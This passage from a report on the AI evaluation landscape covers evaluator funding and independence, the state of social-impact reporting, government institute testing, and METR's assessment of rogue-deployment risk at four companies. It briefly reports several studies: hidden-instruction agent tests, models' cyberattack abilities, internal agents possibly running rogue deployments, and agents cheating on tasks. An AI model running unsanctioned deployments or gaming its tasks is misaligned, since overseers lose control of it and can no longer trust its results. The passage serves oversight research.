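The study also found that developers fund some of the organizations that help evaluate their models. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it. This can be direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and OpenAI says the compensation never depends on the results. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside testers for their time and has measures to ensure that payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. It also checks testers for commercial dependence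 before working with them. Meta didn't say whether its testers were financially independent.

The amounts are harder to find. The terms of the agreement are confidential under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, so an assessor may not be free to disclose its fee. A funding map can show that OpenAI pays assessors, but usually not what share of an assessor's income the payments make up.

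METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it significant free access to their models. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In an earlier fundraising statement, METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

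Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, does accept such donations. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing directly from AI developers and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. Transluce's developer funding for 2025 is therefore 38% of revenue if employees' donations are counted, and zero if only company payments are.

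Anthropic has made a much larger commitment to the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, is also one of Meta's outside partners on biological risk. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist.

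### Does payment threaten independence?

Evaluators want to be hired again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies that choose and pay their own evaluators can shop around, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. It compares this to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron's accounts and overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions in consulting fees from the company.

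Developers reply that payment doesn't depend on the findings. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't guarantee another contract after a critical one. Arthur Andersen had a conflict of interest even without a fee tied to its conclusions, because it had other business to lose. Koivula and Tlaie rely on evidence from financial auditing and give no example of an AI evaluator softening a finding for money. The incentive is real, but how much it has affected AI evaluations is unknown.

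The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, says in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that evaluators inside AI companies should accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. The Forum published it on the same day as the Accenture announcement. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business.

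An evaluator that refuses payment can still have a conflict of interest, because it also needs access to models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes an earlier Forum standard for not addressing the risk that evaluators will go easy on a company to keep their access. He also objects that the standard doesn't cover pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The access problem applies to METR as much as to a paid contractor, since a developer could refuse to let either test its next model.

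Philanthropic funding can also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces links between AI investors, their charities and the evaluators those charities support, and argues that passing money through a non-profit may not be enough to earn public trust. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Evaluators who turn down developers' money still have to compete with AI companies for staff, so they may depend more heavily on the few foundations willing to fund them, which could add to the concentration that the study found.

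### A pooled fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19–100 billion per company, so each would contribute about $10–50 million, which they say is similar to the average audit fees of large American companies. For comparison, Anthropic's commitment to the Accenture partnership averages at least $200 million a year, although that money is for building capacity as well as carrying out assessments.

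An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set eligibility rules and approve evaluation methods. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and any assessor that worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money by expanding its AI Safety Fund. *Key Institutional Considerations* also discusses pooled funding, including mandatory fees set by rule, which would make it harder for a company to withdraw its money after a bad report.

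A pooled fund would address the main problem with direct payment by weakening the link between a favourable report and the next contract. It could also reduce duplication, because its managers would see all the proposed work. But if it replaced several separate funders, it would concentrate funding further, and a risk that its managers overlooked might go untested across the industry. A list of approved methods could make this worse by steering assessors towards the same tests. Using several selection panels with different expertise would help, though it would make coordination harder.

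The fund would not control access to unreleased models. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have enough access to do their work, but unless the law or a contract required that access, a developer could still give a critical assessor two days with a model and give a friendlier assessor two months.

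## Who evaluates bias, privacy, environmental cost and other social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mapped who reports on questions that have no column in the Safety Index, such as whether a model repeats stereotypes, how much electricity its training used, and what the people who labelled its training data earned. A revised version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers are part of the EvalEval Coalition, which also builds public records of AI evaluations. They read 186 reports that 54 developers published with new models, and 248 sources that came out later. Of the later sources, 211 were by outsiders, 17 were by developers about their own models, and 20 were by developers about both their own and other companies' models. The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

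The outside sources are mainly academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models). The researchers looked at reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but left them out of the numbers, because those reports mostly cover other domains, such as biosecurity. The results therefore can't show how developers compare with outsiders in testing for dangerous capabilities.

The study's seven dimensions come from a taxonomy that Irene Solaiman, one of its authors, published with colleagues in 2023. Bias covers stereotypes and demeaning portrayals of social groups. Sensitive content covers output such as hate speech or culturally offensive material. Unequal performance means a model works worse for some people, such as speakers of less common languages. Privacy mainly concerns whether a model leaks personal data it memorized in training. The other three dimensions concern how a company makes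 and runs a model: its environmental cost, its financial cost, and the pay and working conditions of the people who label data and filter harmful material.

### Scoring the detail in a report

Annotators gave each release report a score from 0 to 3 in every dimension, which makes 1,302 scores. Suppose a developer is reporting on gender bias:

- **0:** The report doesn't mention bias, or mentions it only in general terms.
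- **1:** The developer writes that it checks its models for gender bias, without details.
- **2:** The developer reports that the model gave stereotyped answers to 12% of the questions in a named benchmark, but doesn't explain how it ran the test.
- **3:** The developer also describes the questions, prompts and scoring, and warns that the questions cover only stereotypes common in English-speaking countries.

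The rules for environmental and financial cost are looser. A report scores 1 if it names the chips and the training time, because a reader could use those to estimate the cost. It scores 2 if it gives a figure, and 3 if it also explains where the figure came from. Meta's release of Llama 3.3 scored 3 for environmental cost. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies can account for the emissions of the AI they buy, describes Llama 3.3's model card as one of the few public estimates of training emissions. The model card gives a total equivalent to 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

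Most of the study's zeros would be entered as "unknown" in a coverage map. The annotators would also have given a 0 to any document that openly admitted to having no evaluation, but they never found one. A score of 1 is weak evidence too, because a sentence saying that a company "checks for bias" would hardly justify an entry of "tested".

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring, and two of them independently scored each of 390 items (20 models in all seven dimensions, plus 250 items from the later sources). They gave the same score 333 times (85%) and came within one point of each other 375 times (96%). Two pairs of scores were at opposite ends of the scale. Raw agreement looks high when most scores are zero, so the study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources. That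 is good enough for comparing large groups of reports, but whether a single model gets a 1 or a 2 may depend on who scored it.

### What developers and outsiders reported

First-party reports, including those published after release, averaged 0.77 out of 3 for detail, while third-party reports averaged 2.64. The table shows how many release reports scored above zero in each dimension and how many outside evaluations the study found. Each outside evaluation is one result for one version of a model, so a single paper can contribute many.

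| Dimension | Release reports scoring above 0 | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 61 of 186 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 (8.06%) | 0 |

About half of the outside evaluations cover sensitive content, so the average of 2.64 mostly reflects how well outsiders document tests for things like toxic language. The figures for environmental and financial cost are inflated because a developer could score above zero just by naming its hardware.

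Developers differed widely. These are average scores across each company's release reports:

| Developer (models) | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment | Privacy | Financial cost | Labour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (15) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Meta (8) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI (17) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
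| Anthropic (9) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral (11) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| xAI (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google has the highest overall average of any developer, at less than half the maximum. At least ten developers, including xAI and Tencent, scored zero in every dimension. Anthropic, which had tests in all five domains of the Safety Index, reported nothing about environmental cost or labour for any of its nine models.

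### The decline in reporting

Environmental reporting has fallen the most. The study's quarterly scores average about 1.6 for models released in 2022, 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. The 2022 average covers only 17 models. Part of the fall comes from a change in who was releasing models, since many developers that joined the sample later never reported much.

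Individual companies' records are more mixed. Meta kept publishing detailed emissions figures up to Llama 4, but its bias score dropped from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4. Google scored 2, 2 and 1 for environmental cost on the first three generations of Gemma, its open-weight models, but zero on every generation of Gemini from 1.0 to 2.5. Google clearly knew how to produce environmental figures, so the Gemini zeros weren't due to a lack of method.

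Bias reporting fell less steeply. The yearly average dropped from about 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025, but the average for the study's last quarter, which included 11 models, was back above 1.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) also supports the environmental finding. It scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that ten disclosed none of the key environmental information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the comparison is rough because both the questions and the set of companies changed. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of declining disclosure, since it reported in 2024 that training had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity but gave no figure in 2025.

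Developers may have been unusually open about environmental costs in the early 2020s. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), which traced the environmental disclosures of notable AI models, found no direct figures for the energy use or emissions of models from 2010 to 2018. For 17% of those models, developers had published enough for an outsider to make an estimate.

### What the regression adds

The regression compares first-party and third-party reports, controlling for the developer, its country and region, the type of organization, whether the model's weights are public, and the year. A simple comparison of averages could mislead if third parties tended to study different models from those developers reported on.

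The difference remained large in six of the seven dimensions. For environmental cost, the odds that a first-party report would reach any given score were about one-eighteenth of the odds for a third-party report. If a third-party report had a 90% chance of scoring at least 2, a comparable first-party report would have about a 33% chance. The gap was smallest for financial cost, where the first-party odds were about one-ninth of the third-party odds, and largest for unequal performance, where they were about one-hundredth.

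Reuel and colleagues say the difference holds in all seven dimensions, but the main regression doesn't support that for labour. There were no third-party reports on labour to compare with, and the estimate is close to zero with a very wide uncertainty range.

In the regression, the odds of a higher score for environmental reporting were about four times as high for reports on models built by universities or non-profits as for reports on companies' models. For financial cost, the odds of a higher score were about twice as high for reports on open-weight models as for reports on closed ones.

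### How far to trust the comparison

The two averages measure somewhat different things, because a developer that says nothing about privacy gets a zero, while a researcher who never tests a model for privacy gets no score. Third-party sources are in the sample because they contain an evaluation, which raises their average regardless of the evaluation's quality.

Release reports alone average about 0.56, and two-thirds of their scores are zeros. A rough correction from the published counts, leaving out the zeros, raises the average to about 1.7. So more than half of the gap between release reports and the outsiders' 2.64 comes from developers who reported nothing, and the rest from developers who reported something in less detail. Someone choosing a model needs the average that includes zeros, because a developer who reports nothing gives them no information to use. But 1.7 is the fairer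 figure for judging whether outsiders document their tests better than developers do.

Even that comparison favours outsiders, because the researchers generally limited their search for outside papers to peer-reviewed work, and reviewers expect a section on methods. A release report is partly a product announcement. The scores may therefore reflect the kind of document as much as the people who ran the tests.

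The scale also doesn't measure whether a test is sound. A bias test with poor questions can earn a 3 if it is described carefully. A developer might run a much better test and earn a 2 because it kept the prompts secret, or a 0 because it published nothing. The study supports the claim that outsiders publish more about bias and sensitive content than developers do, but not that outsiders' tests are better. Fuller reports do let readers judge the tests, however.

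The number of outside evaluations also overstates how many separate efforts there were. The 2,719 evaluations come from at most 231 sources, or about 12 each. They cluster on popular models. For example, Alibaba's models have 134 outside evaluations for sensitive content, while Baidu's have two.

Some of the zeros were temporary because developers published results after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, then published fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared between six and eighteen months after release. Late reports tend to be more complete, but many customers have already chosen a model by then.

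### Gaps that outsiders can fill

Anyone who can send a model questions can often test it for bias, sensitive content or unequal performance, because the evidence is in its answers. If nobody has tested a Baidu model for stereotypes, a funder can pay a university team to do it, even if Baidu doesn't cooperate.

More outside testing would help much less with the other dimensions. To assess labour, a tester would need to know how many people labelled the data, in which countries and on what pay, and prompting a model won't reveal that. Researchers can interview the workers, and the study cites such research on the psychological effects of moderating content. But a researcher who documents bad conditions at a contractor may be unable to find out which models the work went into.

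For financial cost, the study counts outside estimates of what it costs to complete a task with a model. These scored an average of only 1 for companies such as Alibaba, Anthropic and Google. They don't cover what the developer spent on building the model, which is recorded in its accounts.

Outsiders can measure part of an open-weight model's environmental cost by running it on their own hardware and recording the electricity it uses. They can't do that with a closed model, and none of the 184 outside evaluations of Anthropic's models in the study concerns environmental cost. The study found none for DeepSeek's models either, even though their weights are open. Outsiders also can't tell from the weights how much electricity training used. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that only 2,422 of more than two million repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, included a carbon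 emissions field. Many of the repositories are probably small variants of other people's models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often large developers report emissions.

Outside estimates of energy use can be far off when made without the developer's data. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that benchmarks overstate the energy needed to answer a prompt by a factor of 4 to 20. One reason is that a benchmark may process one request at a time, while a company with millions of users processes many together. One outside team estimated that a medium-length Gemini prompt uses 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, while Google's own figure for the median prompt is 0.24 watt-hours. In an older case, an outside estimate of the emissions from training a model was 88 times as high as a calculation that used Google's data on its chips, data centres and electricity supply.

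Google's figure could be wrong even though Google has the data. It also covers a typical prompt across the whole service, which may not resemble a particular customer's prompts. An auditor with access to internal records could check the figure. Outsiders therefore still have a role in evaluating these dimensions, but they need the developer to grant them "outside-the-box" access to internal documents and data.

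Outsiders can evaluate some aspects of privacy, but others require information from the developer. The study found 162 outside evaluations of privacy, and outsiders can try to make a model repeat personal data from its training. Such a test can prove that a leak is possible, but it can't show what personal data the developer collected or whether the people concerned agreed.

Missing evaluations of bias and labour therefore call for different responses from anyone coordinating tests. A new grant could fund the bias evaluations, but the labour evaluations require a developer that is willing or legally obliged to disclose information. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* recommends stronger support for independent evaluators and policies that require developers to be transparent.

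### Why developers leave things out

The ten interviews suggest several reasons but don't show how common each one is. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals. Three worked in universities or civil society, so they were describing developers from outside. The interview guide also called for showing interviewees charts of the trends before asking them to explain the trends, which could have prompted neater explanations than they would otherwise have given.

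Interviewees repeatedly raised commercial priorities. One, who works on model design at a for-profit company, said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or regulation requires them. They added that the company considers bias to a reasonable extent but downplays it in the current political climate. Another, who develops evaluations at a company, called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that firms report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

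That fear may be partly misplaced. The white paper on emissions argues that companies would often gain from disclosure, because their energy use per prompt tends to be lower than outsiders estimate. But a low figure per prompt doesn't help a company much if its total electricity use is rising quickly, and it may prefer not to draw attention to either number.

Sensitive content gets more attention because companies understand that toxic model outputs can damage their reputation. One interviewee added that sensitive content is easier to define and measure, and that it now has better data and metrics. Bias depends more on context, and an academic interviewee said that some stereotypes have no evaluations.

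Some developers lack the means to report. One interviewee from a non-profit cited a shortage of research staff. Another said that developers who rent computing power may not be able to work out their emissions, because some providers won't even reveal the data centre's postcode. A law that applied only to the model's developer might not produce this information, because the cloud company holds it.

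Asking developers directly has worked before. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index began requiring companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Several revealed the computing power behind their models for the first time, and several clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. But for the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

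## What government institutes and independent evaluators report

Testers' own reports describe some tests that no developer's document mentions. They also omit some tests that developers do mention, so a complete map needs both kinds of document.

### UK AISI

The Safety Index lists UK AISI as testing for cyberattack and misalignment risks at Anthropic and cyberattack risks at OpenAI. The institute's own publications describe a much wider range of work. UK AISI lists cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse among the priorities in its research agenda, and elsewhere describes work on safeguards, alignment, autonomy and control (overseeing a system that may be somewhat misaligned). In June 2026 it added RealityTest, a text and speech benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

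These headings don't match the domains in other maps. UK AISI, for example, groups a model's ability to do AI research, copy itself, manipulate people and evade control under autonomy. That heading overlaps three columns of the Safety Index: AI research, manipulation, and scheming and misalignment. Someone who reads that the institute tested a model for "autonomy" can't tell which of those columns to fill in.

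It is also hard to tell which models UK AISI has tested. Its Frontier AI Trends Report gives a total of more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, but the institute's reports name few of them. Most of the recently named systems are Chinese: DeepSeek V4-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Even with one domain per system, a map by model would have more than 30 entries. The Safety Index has three, partly because it covers only one flagship model per developer.

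The UK AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, so it may work on risks that its agenda doesn't mention. The trends report uses a subset of the institute's tasks in each domain, chosen to represent the full suite. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests models before and after deployment, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Developers therefore receive some results that the public does not.

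### CAISI

CAISI's mandate is narrower. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the center's 2025 remit covers the adoption of foreign AI systems and capabilities that could threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its new name reflects its role as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing "commercial SI [super intelligence] systems".

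NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists five CAISI publications on named models since 2025. All five cover models from Chinese developers: a group of DeepSeek models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The Safety Index also credits CAISI with biological and cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A map of CAISI's testing therefore needs to draw on both its own reports, which cover the Chinese models, and system cards, which show its work for OpenAI.

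American models appear in these reports as points of comparison. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* names three DeepSeek models in the 2025 evaluation (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. A map of AI risk testing could therefore use this report for entries on OpenAI as well as DeepSeek.

That was harder a year later, when the text of the Kimi K3 assessment by CAISI and UK AISI described its comparison group only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The two institutes tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which the public versions don't allow (CAISI, 2026), so the developers presumably cooperated. The tests covered a known domain and have published average scores, but they can't go into a cell because the text doesn't name the developers.

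More American results may stay private. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalized a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking ability of advanced US models. NIST's newest entries for the center are a set of incident response practices and a draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until February 2027. Both are guidance for testers and developers, not results for a named model.

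### How the international network divided its tests

UK AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has run the best-documented attempts to share out testing. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until late 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

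The network has published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that a search up to October 2026 found no later one.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes deliberately ran the same two tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one with school mathematics problems and one with reading questions, some of which had no answer. The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. Technical staff met every week, wrote down their settings and used two different software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect.

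In Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the model initially scored 89.9% on the mathematics problems in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the United States' test, although both teams had given it the same worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If only one institute had run the test, nobody would have had a reason to look for the error.

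The reading scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States because the American team had spent more time improving its prompts, not because of an error. The three institutes had agreed on the model and the questions, but not on how much effort to put into the prompts.

Singapore led the main part of the second exercise, with Japan as co-lead, and tested whether Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B would give harmful answers in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists 699 prompts for each language, and members helped translate over 6,000 prompts in total. Singapore ran every test and wrote a guide for scoring the answers. The other institutes then had their own speakers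 score one to three languages each.

Australia deliberately reran the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. An AI model scored all the answers, and people checked its judgements. Its judgements differed from theirs most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers, so a shortage of training text in a language can't fully explain the differences. Britain led a separate cybersecurity part. France supplied its own benchmark for that part, and Japan and South Korea translated existing ones.

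The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which can use software tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Nine members took part, all except the United States. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two other models judged their actions. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or the request was vague enough to go wrong.

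Britain led the cybersecurity tests. Three members (UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia) ran them on two further models, using 40 hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 tasks from a second benchmark, Intercode. All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed different settings one at a time, such as the token limit, the instructions or the tools available to the agent. Several institutes divided up the analysis, which included checking transcripts for nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving up early or repeating useless actions.

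The table combines the roles recorded in the evaluation report and in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* for this third exercise.

| Member | Information leakage and fraud | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran the main tests; wrote the scoring guides | none recorded |
| United Kingdom | none recorded | Led; ran tests; supplied the statistical model |
| Australia | Checked the English scoring; added measures; translated and scored | Ran tests; analysed results |
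| EU AI Office | none recorded | Ran tests; analysed results |
| France | Contributed tasks; ran tests with another model and different judging instructions; translated and scored | none recorded |
| South Korea | Ran tests with other settings and model sizes; checked the English scoring; translated and scored | Analysed results |
| Japan | Checked the English scoring; translated and scored | none recorded |
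| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and scored | Analysed results |
| Canada | Translated and scored | Analysed results |

### What the institutes learned about sharing work

Dividing a test creates new ways for it to fail. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a translator changed a name in a task but the matching software tool kept the old one, so the agent failed for a reason unrelated to its safety. Scorers also disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether it is unsafe to unblock a website or to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The report recommends settling such cases before the tests begin.

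Dividing the settings in the cybersecurity tests among the institutes worked better. Most changes to the settings made little difference to the agents' success. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra solutions, and the uncertainty in the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts. Every institute would otherwise have had to find these results separately. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* acknowledges that they may not hold for stronger models.

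The two accounts differ on one finding. In the full report, Seah and colleagues say that Model E did worse as the temperature setting, which controls randomness, went up, while Model F was barely affected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. The full report is probably right, because the researchers also report that F's other settings limited the variety of its answers, which would make temperature matter less. Outsiders can't rerun the test to check, because both models are anonymous.

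In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the tests, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running the models in any of them. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that members who don't run the models contribute to a test without gaining the ability to conduct one themselves. It recommends that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

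The study acknowledges that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and that the documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Running tests centrally also avoids a problem seen in the first exercise, where technical differences alone produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points when three institutes ran the same test. The cybersecurity part of the third exercise is a reasonable compromise. Its three testers ran the models themselves but established a common baseline first. That approach would let members such as Kenya build their own capacity without making the results impossible to compare.

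The network's exercises add very little to a coverage map. The first measured mathematics, reading and language ability, none of which is a risk domain. The second named the two models in its multilingual tests but did not match the results to them, so the map can list Mistral and Google only as "tested", without scores. The third withheld the names of all the models in its main tests, so those results can't be assigned to any developer. The network stated that its purpose was to improve testing methods. It has shown that institutes can divide the work of a single test, but it has published no case in which they divided up a list of new models or risks.

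In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, covering how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities and keep results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a paper by the French institute on what to test when time and money are short. The French institute advises evaluators to ask first whose decision the result would change, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. If institutes follow this advice without coordinating, several could start with the same light test of the same model.

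### METR's report on four companies

METR's largest recent publication, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. For the report, published in May, METR examined all four companies over the same four weeks, looking at the agents they used internally.

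In a map organized by developer, the report fills four cells in one column. Like METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, it covers companies rather than models, and METR did not time it to a product launch. System cards would be a poor source for the same information because they accompany released models, whereas METR focused on the most capable systems inside each company, whether or not customers could use them.

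Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR published a public report. The companies saw a draft a week earlier but had no right to approve it, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some reports for approval.

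The participants could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It states that, except where noted, nothing important to those conclusions is missing, though it removed some interesting supporting details without comment. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided obvious comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

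Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and this is the most important concession for mapping who tests what. A company could therefore read its private report and then withdraw. If six companies had joined and two had left this way, the published report would still list four participants, and the two missing companies might well be the ones with the worst results. There is no evidence that this happened, but the public record would look the same if it had.

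METR's home page lists Amazon alongside the four companies as a past partner in piloting "frontier risk assessments", but METR may be referring to a different project. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), even a relationship with a developer can be confidential. Amazon's entry in this column should therefore be "unknown".

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. This is a joint conclusion, so it is little help in judging whether one company's controls are weaker than another's. But METR saw information from four competitors at once, which no system card provides. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

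### Tests that need no invitation

A company can't withdraw from a test that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the model on 23 July.

One test used a public benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

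The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The report therefore provides evidence about both the model's ability and its safeguards, for a developer that the Safety Index leaves out. However, CAISI explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run. As a result, CAISI's overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on one benchmark and is less certain than its estimates for other models. The simulated network also had no defenders. The report covers only cyberattack, so it does not change Moonshot's other cells.

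Such tests add to the map's coverage of developers in the Safety Index. UK AISI's measurements of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 fill two cyberattack cells that were unknown, which raises total coverage from 22 to 24 of the 45 cells (53%) and external coverage from 13 to 15 (33%). These figures assume that the map accepts tests carried out after release and counts a newer Z.ai model than the one in the original grid.

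CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek also contain findings that fit none of the five domains. In 2025 CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship in the company's models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such an estimate can't fill a cell for biological risk or scheming, but it helps a tester judge whether filling an empty cell is urgent, because a model that resembles last year's American systems probably has dangers that somebody has already measured in those systems.

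Private evaluators do similar work. In October 2026, Apollo Research published findings on how Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reasons about the effects of its own training, which gives Z.ai an entry under scheming and misalignment. In December, Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how often agents from several developers cheat on their tasks. The tracker includes xAI, for which the Safety Index listed no outside tester.

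Uninvited testing is most informative for developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish their weights but few risk evaluations. With a closed model, an uninvited tester has only a customer's access. The main drawback of testing open-weight models after release is that the developer can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

### Domains, developers and publication

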